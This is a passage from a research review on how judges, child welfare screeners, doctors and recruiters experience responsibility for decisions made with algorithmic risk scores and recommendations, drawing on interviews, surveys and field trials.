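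Some participants also read a disclaimer that made it harder to pass responsibility to an adviser. The disclaimer changed their ratings of the human adviser's responsibility but not the algorithm's. They may never have expected the algorithm to take any responsibility. Because the ratings were about the adviser, they do not show whether participants would have felt less responsible themselves after taking a human's advice.

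*Me and the Other. Why we can’t blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes three experiments in which more than 400 managers considered using sensitive personal information about job candidates to make recruitment more effective. Managers took more responsibility themselves for a possible ethical breach when an algorithm had recommended it than when the human resources department had. In morally neutral cases, the source of the advice made no difference.

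Aschauer and colleagues found that a blamable AI reduced felt responsibility about as much as a blamable human. This may be because a poor sales forecast is a mistake but not a moral wrong, and the managers in their study were explicitly promised that they could blame the adviser. A recruiter who misuses private information has no such promise. She can tell herself that specialists thought it was acceptable if human resources approved it, but not if the approval came from an algorithm.

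In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among members of the public. Participants imagined approving bank loans with either a colleague or an AI, then learned that an audit had blamed their team for discriminatory lending. They rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 on average when their partner was an AI and 40.8 when it was a colleague. In another of the paper's four studies, about loans that customers couldn't afford, the averages were 58.9 and 48.5.

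The researchers argue that people see AI as less autonomous and therefore consider the human the one who could have acted differently. Their evidence comes from a study in which participants judged another employee rather than themselves. The researchers did not test this explanation when they asked people about their own responsibility.

The scale also makes these results hard to interpret. Participants divided responsibility between themselves and their partner on a single slider, so they had to take any responsibility they did not give the AI. Someone who thought holding software responsible was absurd would have moved the slider towards herself even if she felt no worse about the loans. Nyilasy and colleagues could have checked this by asking participants to rate themselves and their partner separately.

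For now, the recruitment experiments with managers provide better evidence that people feel more responsible when advice comes from a machine than from a colleague. If that applies to real decisions, replacing a colleague's second opinion with software may leave staff feeling more responsible for an ethical breach, even though they have no more say in the decision.

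## How judges and pretrial officers describe their use of risk scores

Judges who see risk scores at bail hearings generally say that the decision is theirs and the score is one tool among several. Many also say they cite the score when it supports what they want to do and set it aside when it doesn't. The evidence, from interviews, surveys and court records, covers how judges talk about scores and what they decide, but the researchers did not ask judges to rate how responsible they felt for a particular decision.

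### Who does what in a five-minute hearing

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts between July 2022 and July 2023. Court staff reported that bail hearings lasted from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most often about five. Before the hearing, a pretrial officer checks the defendant's record, usually interviews him, and enters the answers into the risk tool. The judge has seen only the police's account of the arrest. In court, the officer presents the score, the prosecutor and the public defender each argue for an outcome, and the judge discusses the case aloud and rules. One judge described receiving the reports "as the case is being called."

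*Practitioner Perceptions of the Use and Utility of Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Terranova, Ward and colleagues, 2020) reports on 14 focus groups with 109 people who work in bail hearings in Colorado. One judge complained that lawyers on both sides cite the score when it favours them and disregard it when it doesn't, which left the judge without help from either.

The table lists what each person could reasonably claim as their own work and what they could attribute to someone else. The entries are based on their jobs, not on anything they told researchers.

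| Person | Part in the hearing | Can claim | Can attribute to others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrial officer | Gathers the facts and completes the score | Accurate facts and any advice on conditions | The tool's formula and the ruling |
| Prosecutor | Usually asks for detention or strict conditions | The request and the evidence behind it | The score and the ruling |
| Public defender | Asks for release | The argument for the defendant | The score and the ruling |
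| Judge | Decides | The ruling | The estimate of risk and any facts that nobody mentioned |

The people who designed the tool are not present when a judge decides whether to release a defendant. If she releases him and he hurts someone, she can point to his low score, but she made the decision, not the officer or the software.

### When judges cite the score

Esthappan found that judges used scores selectively to cope with heavy caseloads, conflicting legal duties and publicity. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said that when he saw a high score, he looked for the reasons behind it and considered whether he agreed. But he also found scores most useful when he was in a hurry and had not read the file, so a score may matter most when the judge is least able to check it.

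American law requires judges to impose the least restrictive conditions that will work, and also to protect the public. Judge Garcia told Esthappan about a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack, whose long record produced a high score. She dismissed the score. Several months later, Esthappan watched her detain a man despite his low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, and the score did not reflect the weapon. She interrupted the public defender's argument about the score to order detention.

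Judge Miller advised colleagues to follow the tool for defendants they already meant to release without conditions, since it would be more accurate than their instincts. In other cases, Miller said, they should treat it like a self-driving Tesla: "Keep your hands on the wheel, even though auto pilot's doing its job." This is fairly close to a statement about feeling responsible, but Miller was describing how judges should behave, not how a decision had felt.

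Publicity worried many of the judges. Judge Jones thought "that could have been any of us" when seeing news stories about released defendants who had hurt someone. Judge Hall admitted that when a victim wanted someone locked up, "sometimes we'll use it [the risk score] as a justification" for doing something else. Judges began most of the hearings Esthappan observed by declaring, "The decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment." When they departed from a score, they habitually said they were doing so "despite" the score and added a brief moral assessment of the case.

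Esthappan concludes that judges use scores mainly to justify punitive decisions and to shift accountability to the tool. The evidence that judges use scores selectively is strong, but the evidence that they do so mainly to be punitive is weaker. Hall's example is about releasing someone whom a victim wanted detained, and Garcia was both harsher and more lenient than scores suggested. Esthappan watched hearings in only one of the four courts and did not systematically measure how scores affected decisions. The article also draws on interviews with 11 pretrial officers, 18 public defenders and 17 prosecutors for context, but it does not quote them, so readers cannot compare their accounts with the judges'.

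Hall might tell a victim that the score guided him and still feel fully responsible for the release. Citing the score might also protect him from blame less than he expects, since Americans in survey experiments did not blame a judge less for following an algorithm.

Judges have other ways to limit what they feel responsible for. Judge Davis was frustrated that her county had no mental health clinic and nowhere for homeless defendants to go, but she told herself, "my role is not to help in that way." Judge Thomas prepared carefully for hearings and claimed not to mind what the public thought of the decisions, but added, "I do care if they think I'm not paying attention." Thomas seems to have felt more responsible for handling cases carefully than for being popular, and a risk score cannot provide that care.

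### How often judges say they agree

*What Do Criminal Justice Professionals Think About Risk Assessment at Pretrial?*, a 2019 survey led by the sociologist Matthew DeMichele, covered judges, lawyers and pretrial staff in 30 jurisdictions. Esthappan reports that 63% of the judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations.

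If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% usually decided in line with a tool that they did not usually agree with. They may have deferred to it or reached the same result for another reason, such as a prosecutor not asking for detention, but the percentages don't show which. A judge who deferred might feel that the decision was not quite hers, while one who decided for another reason would have no reason to feel that way.

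*The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) draws on follow-up interviews with judges in three cities that had adopted the PSA early. Even the most enthusiastic judges tended to see the tool as confirming a decision they had already reached. They thought it was most useful for younger and less experienced colleagues. One judge praised the tool but insisted that "judges are the definitive answer." Judges said they would consider overriding it in cases involving weapons, mental illness or a frightened victim of domestic violence.

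A judge who thinks the tool only confirms her decisions can follow it nearly every time and still regard each decision as hers, and she may be right. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the first randomised trial of the PSA in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the PSA's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their rates of mistaken release and mistaken detention did not differ significantly from those in cases without the PSA. This could mean that the tool mostly recommended what judges would have done anyway, or that it improved some decisions and worsened about as many.

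Recent surveys add little because they include so few judges. Knes, Lowder and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments*, surveyed 146 American professionals, of whom about 12 were judges. In a student project at George Mason University, Reuter gave some of 122 professionals a risk score, with or without a guideline for using it, and found that neither the score nor the guideline affected their confidence in release decisions. About a tenth of the 122 were judges, and confidence may not reflect a sense of responsibility, since a judge can feel wholly responsible for a decision she is very unsure of.

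### Judges who ignore the tool

Other judges often do not follow the tools they are given. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges had departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*.

In 2020, Pennsylvania told its criminal courts to consult a new risk assessment tool when sentencing. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other legal officials there and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. Some called it "useless" or "a waste of time", and others did not know that their courts were supposed to be using it. One judge did not know how the recommendation would arrive.

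Some of these judges insisted that the decision was theirs. One said, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot." Another refused to keep a defendant in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so." But Pruss found that such objections were secondary. After years of protest, the state had removed the risk scores from what judges saw. The remaining version only encouraged them to order more information about low- and high-risk defendants, often a report that told them little they could not learn by talking to the defendant. A judge who ignores a tool because it is unhelpful, or because she has never heard of it, is not necessarily objecting to sharing responsibility with it.

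The sociologists Angèle Christin and Sarah Brayne describe stronger resistance. Christin observed judges and prosecutors using a pretrial risk tool, and Brayne observed police officers using crime-prediction software. According to Esthappan, judges in one southern county saw the scores as a way to supervise their discretion and strip the skill from their work, and effectively ignored the scores. Pruss adds that the professionals in these studies feared others could use the technology to monitor their performance.

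These judges seem to have felt that the tool threatened their ownership of decisions, whereas Hall found it convenient to point to. The difference may depend partly on who else sees the score. A judge who chooses when to mention a score controls how it reflects on her, but a supervisor who counts her overrides can use the same score as evidence against her.

### The officers who produce the scores

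Pretrial officers enter the facts into the tool and often have to decide what to do with the result. Terranova and colleagues spoke to 41 officers and supervisors. One officer wanted the tool to be "a starting point" to which staff would add their professional judgement. A supervisor said that once the score arrives, "it is on me to decide" what the defendant will have to do. The score estimated the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest, but not whether drug tests or regular check-ins would reduce it. The supervisor said staff ordered random drug testing for everyone "because we don't know."

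Few people in these courts expressed a feeling of responsibility as clearly as that supervisor. The comment was about deciding how to act on a prediction, where the algorithm offered little help. All six counties in the study had a grid that matched risk categories to levels of supervision, but the grid did not determine which conditions would help a particular defendant.

Officers can also influence the score itself. Christin and Brayne, among others, found that court officers sometimes adjust a tool's inputs to bring the result closer to their own view of the defendant, which researchers call "criteria tinkering". Some discretion over inputs is legitimate. Five of the 12 facts in Colorado's tool came from the defendant's own answers. If a man with many alcohol-related offences denied having a drinking problem, some counties counted the problem anyway, while others took his word for it.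 Officers who check an answer against records are trying to get the fact right, but if they pick an answer to get the score they want, they are presenting their own recommendation as the tool's.

Officers can disagree with the tool more openly by recommending an override. In the mid-Atlantic city studied by Angelova and colleagues, they could do this if a supervisor approved, and did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. The judge could then see that the officer disagreed with the tool. An officer who adjusts the inputs instead has more influence on the decision but looks less responsible for it, because the judge sees only a number and may believe that she is following an algorithm when she is really following the officer.

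In the southern court Esthappan studied, judges hardly knew the pretrial officers and were more sceptical of the risk scores than judges in courts where the two groups had closer relationships.

Officers also worry about their workload. Pennsylvania's probation officers write the extra reports that the sentencing tool encouraged judges to order, and they told Pruss that they had feared "a flood of cases". They were relieved that judges ignored the tool, more because of the workload than because of concerns about responsibility.

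### What judges' decisions reveal

Judges often justify overrides by saying they have information the tool lacks. One judge interviewed by DeMichele and colleagues said a judge's role was to "connect those dots". Another guessed that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool 60%, and the two together about 80%.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges' extra knowledge improves their decisions. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a lenient judge will release more people who go on to miss court or commit crimes, even if she is excellent at judging risk. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 misbehave. If only 14 of the 80 defendants the algorithm rated safest would have misbehaved, the judge chose worse than the algorithm. The researchers could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved because similar cases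 were assigned more or less at random to judges who differed in leniency.

Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. The researchers calculated that nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, so the judge who guessed 80% was right that a person and a tool can do better together, but wrong about how often they do.

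The better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, for example, and too little to aggravating factors that did predict misconduct. They also became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had allegedly committed a serious violent offence while on release. This resembles Judge Jones's reaction to the news, although these were different judges and the study measured only what they did.

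Judges have little chance to discover that their overrides are poor. A judge who wrongly detains someone never learns that he would have returned to court, so she can sincerely take responsibility for her overrides while believing they are much better than they are.

Judge Anderson stressed to Esthappan that she makes her own decisions, but a judge could believe this and still decide partly with voters in mind. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges more closely followed recommendations to detain before a partisan election, and that pretrial misconduct hardly changed when they did. The approaching election affected whom they detained without noticeably improving their decisions.

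There is also reason to doubt that judges treat a score as just one of many factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research from the 1970s in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule with two factors best predicted the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants, and records from two British courts showed a similar pattern. None of this research involved risk scores, but it suggests that the reasons judges give may not accurately reflect what decided the case, whether or not those reasons include a risk score.

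Some of the reasons judges give for distrusting risk scores can mislead about the effects of overriding them. Several of Esthappan's judges distrusted high scores that might partly reflect a defendant's race. But research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review found that when Virginia judges departed from a sentencing tool's advice, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that research on how judges respond to risk scores comes overwhelmingly from the United States, where many judges face elections. Research on British courts is an exception. Judges with secure appointments may have less use for a score as a public excuse, but there is little evidence either way.

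### Wisconsin's warning labels

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to keep judges responsible for sentencing decisions by setting rules for how they use risk scores. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, according to the opinion published by FindLaw. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. According to Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, he argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a formula that the tool's developer kept secret.

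The court ruled against Loomis because the score had not determined his sentence and the sentencing judge had independent reasons for it. A concurring justice, quoted in Cetient's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, objected to describing the issue as whether judges may rely on COMPAS, and agreed only that they may consider it along with many other factors. Judges describe their own use of scores in similar terms. But a judge can find independent reasons after a score has influenced her, so requiring such reasons affects her explanation of a sentence more than her decision.

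The court also said that warnings must accompany the scores, as ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported. The warnings cover the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its formula and whether anyone has validated the tool for the local population. A judge could read them all and still feel that the software had made the decision.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested these warnings on 878 Americans who had served as jurors or had other jury experience. Participants decided whether to grant bail in 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence in those estimates, but not their bail decisions. Simpler wording made no difference, and neither did telling participants that the tool was not very accurate.

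The participants were not judges, and they decided bail, whereas the Wisconsin ruling was about sentencing. Their confidence is also not a measure of responsibility. Still, the results give no reason to expect that a printed warning will make a judge decide more independently. Engel and Grgić-Hlača did get participants to follow the tool less by combining strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, but participants stopped following it mostly in cases where its prediction was closer to the truth.

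## What mandates do to caseworkers' and clinicians' ownership of decisions

Some institutions tell staff what to do with an algorithm's output, while Wisconsin's courts warn judges about risk scores but let them sentence as they see fit. In one Pennsylvania county, some child welfare workers told researchers that they had agreed with an algorithm against their own judgement because they thought managers were counting their overrides. In an experiment, volunteers felt less responsible only when they were allowed just one action. The research on working professionals consists of interviews and records of decisions, so the claim that mandates make them feel less responsible is still an inference.

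### From having to look to having to obey

Mandates differ in how much they leave the worker to decide.

| What the rule requires | What the worker still decides | What she can attribute to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look at the output | What to do | The estimate |
| Follow the output by default | Whether this case is an exception | The default |
| Justify an override or get approval for it | Whether an exception is worth arguing for | The default, and any refusal to approve an override |
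| Follow the output in every case | How carefully to enter the facts and carry out the decision | The decision itself |

These entries are inferred from the rules, not from what workers have said. A default changes the worker's question from "Should we investigate this family?" to "Is there a reason not to?" If she never asks the second question, she may feel that she made no decision, even though she could have overridden the default.

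A rule can also be stronger or weaker in practice than on paper. Pennsylvania told its judges to consult a sentencing tool, and most ignored it. Kentucky required judges to give a reason for overriding a recommendation, but accepted reasons as short as two words. A similar rule would be much more demanding if a manager read the reasons and counted the overrides.

### A neglect call in Allegheny County

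Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used an algorithm called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. Suppose a teacher phones the county's hotline to say that two young children keep arriving at school hungry and dirty. State law lets the county decide whether to investigate a report like this. A call screener questions the teacher, looks up the family's records and runs the tool, which gives the family a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely a judge is to order a child removed from the home within two years.

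According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number if the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home. The software then selects an investigation by default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the label is "low-risk protocol" and the default is not to investigate. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and there is no default.

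The screener then makes a recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. A supervisor who decides against investigating a family with a score of 18 or more has to go through an override process (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*). If the county investigates, the caseworker who visits the family never sees the score.

The hotline also handles cases in which nobody can choose whether to investigate. For example, state law requires an investigation when a caller reports bodily injury or sexual abuse. One screener may therefore deal with a compulsory investigation, a default and a simple score on the same day. The hotline would be a good place to ask the same people how responsible they feel under each arrangement.

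The score alone is a prediction, and the protocol turns it into a recommendation. A supervisor can therefore accept the prediction and still reject the default. One supervisor gave the example of a 15- or 16-year-old who gets a high score when the only complaint is skipping school. The family's history might well make a removal within two years more likely, but the supervisor did not think truancy put the teenager at high risk.

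### What screeners and supervisors said

The same researchers spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The workers talked a lot about pressure and whom they had to answer to, though the researchers did not ask them to rate how responsible they felt.

Workers knew that an internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often they overrode the high-risk protocol. They did not know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but in some months they thought they had exceeded an unspoken limit. Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgement. One worker described helping screeners who asked whether they really had to assign a case that raised no safety concerns, because "you don't want to be accused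 of not using the tool".

One supervisor also said that caseworkers had complained about being sent to investigate families whom the supervisor had not wanted to investigate either. The supervisor could not easily explain the decision, because caseworkers do not see the score. Even if a recommendation can protect supervisors from blame, it is little help with caseworkers who don't know what the algorithm recommended.

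This supervisor had to account for a decision that went against their own judgement, so they may have felt highly accountable for it but felt little ownership of it.

Workers found it tedious to write down a reason, although doing so might be expected to increase ownership and the tool's designers hoped it would make them reflect. They were unsure whether anyone would use what they wrote, and some of the replies they received only explained why the score was right. One worker said that giving feedback "does not feel like a two-way street". Some agreed with the default partly to avoid the extra writing, as McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts when every override carries a fixed burden.

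Other workers insisted that the tool did not control them. One screener often agreed with the score but said, "I decide whatever I think." Another said the score had never changed a recommendation but then, while a researcher was watching, switched from advising against an investigation to advising one. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it", although the score was too low to trigger the mandatory protocol. The pressure to agree seems to have spread to cases the rule did not cover. This screener may have misjudged the tool's influence, like the American doctors who did not report how much AI had changed their decisions.

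Workers can agree with the score without giving in to pressure. All four supervisors and some of the screeners said the score helped when they were unsure or, in one case, short of time. A worker who treats a high score as one more reason to investigate may still regard the decision as hers.

The county mentions these complaints in its 2024 summary but concludes that staff use the tool prudently and that it has improved their decisions. The county plans to give each screener feedback on when their overrides help or harm. Such feedback, which bail judges rarely get, could give workers better grounds for confidence in their own decisions. But workers who already feel watched might take it as another warning about overriding too often.

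As in bail decisions, fear of a public tragedy may also explain some agreement with the high-risk protocol. The same fear would discourage supervisors from following the low-risk protocol, because following it means taking no action on a reported family. Researchers could separate the effect of the mandate from that fear by comparing how often supervisors override each protocol in cases they find equally doubtful.

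*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes a similar mixture of lost discretion and added work, based on two years of observation at a child welfare agency. Caseworkers collected information about families, entered it into algorithms and then did extra work to repair the disruption the algorithms caused. Saxena and Guha argue that such tools move discretion away from frontline staff. They also note that the public criticizes child welfare agencies both when they remove children and when they fail to protect them. Individual caseworkers may well expect to answer for a child's death after an algorithm has narrowed their choices, but the criticism Saxena and Guha describe is aimed at agencies.

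### Overriding a score that was wrong

An error in the Allegheny tool provided an unusual test of whether staff under a mandate still use their own judgement. For more than two years after the launch, the software miscalculated some of the inputs to the score, often recording a zero where the family had a history. Screeners did not know about the error, but they could look up the correct records themselves. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions up to the end of 2017.

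Staff overrode mandatory investigations more often when the tool had marked the case by mistake, even though not investigating required a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, but 57% of those where the correct score would not have triggered the mark. Because the 66% includes these mistaken marks, the gap between correctly and mistakenly marked cases must be more than nine percentage points.

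The county's summary cites an earlier estimate that supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory investigations. The two estimates may cover different sets of cases, but both suggest that overriding was common in the tool's early days.

Staff were also good at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, but 15% of the others. Screeners had no default to override in this range, and they seem to have reached their own view from the call and the records.

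The mandate's effect is harder to determine. Before the county adopted the tool, it investigated 58% of the families who would have scored high enough for a mandatory investigation. Afterwards, it investigated 71%. The county introduced the score and the rule together, so the rise could reflect the new information, the pressure to follow the default, or both. An investigation that followed a mistaken mark was also not necessarily unwarranted, since a family whose correct score was 17 might still have needed a visit.

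De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff caught errors partly because they had learned to make these decisions without a score. If so, newer staff might do worse. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compares screeners who had worked at the hotline before the tool with those who joined later. The newer screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely, but Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that these screeners were worse at compensating for the errors. Senior screeners were also more likely than newer ones to recommend investigating similar families with the same score, so part of the difference may reflect how cautious each group was.

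Newer screeners may still experience an override differently. At least four of the nine screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had never done the job without the tool. Someone who has always worked with a default may find it harder to say what she would have decided alone, and so may be less likely to notice when a decision isn't hers.

The error study covers only the first 17 months after launch, when overriding may have been easier. Workers interviewed several years later believed they disagreed with the tool less than before. They had grown used to it and had given up hope that their feedback would improve it.

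### When nobody has to follow the score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 child welfare referrals in Colorado. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score like Allegheny's but were free to ignore it. They consulted it in at least 73% of these decisions, so requiring them to do so could have added the score to at most another 27%.

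Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when the teams handling their cases had access to the score, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family with a long history. They did not simply investigate more of the families with high scores. The gains were largest in complicated cases, including those where the teams had said they were uncertain.

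Grimon and Mills also simulated a rule that made investigation mandatory above a certain score. They had to simulate it because the law did not allow them to let the algorithm decide alone. They found that the teams probably did better than the rule would have. The simulation does not cover a default that workers can override, which is what Allegheny has.

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo report a second trial in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (2026), covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records when deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and hardly changed for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. These supervisors shifted their decisions toward the scores more than the Colorado teams did, although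 they too kept their discretion.

Advice can also lose its influence over time. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers a large county in the western United States where a technical problem let teams see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk families but did not change how they handled high-risk ones. The effect on low-risk families was concentrated in the early months and then weakened.

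Workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, thought they had come to disagree with the tool less. A mandate backed by monitoring may keep a score influential when workers would otherwise have come to ignore it. The comparison is rough because the Allegheny evidence relies on workers' memories, while the other evidence comes from records in a different county.

Both trials found benefits for children even though staff did not have to follow the score, which weakens the argument that a mandate is necessary. The trials provide less evidence about ownership. A Colorado team that disagreed with a score had no default to overturn, so its members had little reason to feel that they had lost control of the decision. But about five people made each decision together, and a social worker may feel less responsible for a group's choice than for her own, with or without an algorithm.

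### Doctors and a compulsory antibiotic tool

Doctors disagree about whether a mandate would move responsibility to the hospital. For *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?* (2023), Huang, George and colleagues interviewed 30 doctors at a hospital in Vellore, India, and 15 at the National Centre for Infectious Diseases in Singapore. They described an AI tool that would recommend antibiotics and asked, among other things, what would happen if doctors had to use it. The Singapore doctors already had a simpler, rule-based decision-support system, while the Vellore hospital had none.

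Most of the doctors thought they would remain legally liable because they made the final decision. Others thought the hospital should share responsibility if it made the tool mandatory. A senior consultant in Singapore said, "If you make it mandatory, it is the hospital's responsibility." But a consultant in India said, "Whatever system is used, the liability is physicians."

Some of this disagreement may come from the word "mandatory". A hospital could require doctors to open the tool before prescribing, or it could stop them from prescribing anything other than what the tool recommends. One senior resident said that responsibility stays with clinicians unless the hospital makes the recommendation a "hard stop", because otherwise they can choose to follow or override it. On this view, requiring doctors only to look at the advice would leave them as responsible as before.

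These comments are mostly predictions about liability for a tool that did not exist, not reports of how responsible the doctors felt. Participants also told Huang and colleagues that compulsory use could reduce doctors' autonomy and encourage them to rely too much on the tool. One senior consultant said that when something is compulsory, "you feel you will lose your freedom".

Even where a hospital calls its tool voluntary, some junior doctors may have no real say in whether to follow it. A medical officer in Singapore said that if a senior clinician does not want to follow the tool's recommendation, a junior doctor has to go along with that and is not the person with the most legal responsibility. For these doctors, a mandate might replace the senior clinician's instruction with the hospital's and leave their ownership of the decision much as it was.

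Unlike these junior doctors, Allegheny's supervisors have the authority to override, but they worry about using it. Giving staff the formal power to override may not be enough to make them own their decisions. In both places, a worker's sense of freedom seems to depend heavily on how the people above her would react.

### One action left

The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues comes closest to a controlled test of how a mandate's strength affects felt responsibility. Only the volunteers who were permitted a single action were less inclined to agree that "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

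All the volunteers had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject every option, so even those given only one action could refuse it. But refusing left the emergency unresolved, and they did it in only about 3% of decisions. A right to refuse is therefore unlikely to preserve much sense of responsibility if refusing achieves nothing.

An Allegheny supervisor has two real options, to investigate or not, so if the result applies to her, a default alone should not make her feel much less responsible. But the volunteers could choose a different action without writing an explanation or having a manager count how often they disagreed. An option that carries those burdens may feel less available than it looks in the software. Researchers could test this by leaving volunteers with two actions and requiring a written justification for one of them.

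The volunteers with only one action also had a different experience before the final crash. The AI always left a correct action available, so anyone who took the only one offered would have got through the first nine emergencies safely. Volunteers with more options made more mistakes, and crashing earlier through their own choices may have made them more willing to accept responsibility for the last crash. Lack of choice is still the more obvious explanation, but a fairer comparison would give every group the same record of success and failure.

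Cutting the options from six to four or two did not improve the volunteers' decisions. Their performance improved only when the AI left them a single action, which was also when they felt less responsible. They did not hold the developer more responsible as a result.

An institution that removes every alternative to a reliable recommendation may make fewer mistakes, but the person who approves the recommendation may not feel responsible for the mistakes that remain. That is a problem if the institution kept a person in the process so that somebody would take responsibility, as laws on human oversight often intend.

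## Recruiters and loan officers who decide with algorithmic scores

Recruiters and loan officers often make the final decision, but by then software may already have removed most of the applicants or recommended whom to refuse. In interviews, recruiters say they are in control, and one called herself responsible even though she barely checked the candidates her software approved. Research on loan officers mostly tracks how they lend, so little is known about how responsible they feel.

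### Many decisions and little feedback

A bail judge sees or hears about the defendant, who may return to court. A recruiter may reject someone after a glance at a résumé and never hear of him again, even if he excels at a rival company. Lenders know which borrowers defaulted, but not which of the people they refused would have repaid. Recruiters and loan officers also make many decisions. At the Chinese small-business lender studied in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the average officer approved 792 loans in 2024.

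Commercial targets encourage speed. For *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (2021), Li, Lassiter and colleagues interviewed 15 recruiters and HR professionals, mostly in North America, about AI hiring software. One recruiter said the job's measures of success included the time taken to fill a post and the number of interviews per offer.

The legal risk usually falls on the employer. An American applicant who alleges discrimination generally sues the company, and a recruiter has no licence to lose. One HR vice-president told Li and colleagues that the company's lawyers had to approve an assessment tool before she could get funding for it. She worried about lawsuits and bad press for the company rather than for herself. Elisabeth Kelan of King's Business School, quoted in Compare the Cloud's *Employers are treating AI hiring bias as a risk to manage*, found that organisations recast ethical concerns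 about such tools as "legal, reputational or managerial risks". A recruiter whose legal department has approved the software may feel that its fairness is someone else's responsibility, although neither study tested this.

### Applicants the recruiter never sees

Some of the software in Li and colleagues' study searched for candidates, and some scored applicants' written tests, games or recorded interviews. One manager set a cut-off based on how many people had completed the test and how their scores were spread. An HR analyst said staff rarely reviewed the lowest-ranked candidates. The more people a company was hiring for the same job, the less its recruiters took part in evaluating candidates.

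Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the software passes 40 to a recruiter, who hires one. She can feel responsible only for the 39 she turned down, because she never saw the names of the other 360. Whoever set the software's cut-off rejected those 360 without knowing who they were. A survey that asked her about "your hiring decisions" would miss nine tenths of the rejections.

Some recruiters tried to keep the earlier choices for themselves. One technical recruiter had often hired people who met only 75% or 80% of the requirements and then did well, and she feared the software would overlook similar candidates. She searched by hand to "skirt the AI functionality", but noticed that websites were removing the manual options. Her wish to build the shortlist herself is close to decision ownership. Other recruiters complained about out-of-date profiles and duplicate accounts, but these complaints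 concern only their trust in the software.

Li and colleagues describe only one override, and it happened before there was any score to disagree with. A recruiter whose company required an AI assessment was losing strong candidates who refused to take it, so he asked one of them the questions himself. "He was the best hire I made," the recruiter said. He was taking credit for the hire, but his remark does not show how he would have felt if the hire had failed. The researchers did not ask participants how responsible they felt.

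Newer tools can also conduct the interview. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and made every hiring decision. AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, contrary to professional recruiters' forecasts. The experiment does not show whether recruiters felt less ownership of a decision when they had not conducted the interview.

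### Recruiters who feel in control

The closest evidence on felt responsibility comes from recruiters who use generative AI, such as ChatGPT. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews with 22 of them in the United States between September and December 2025. The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions.

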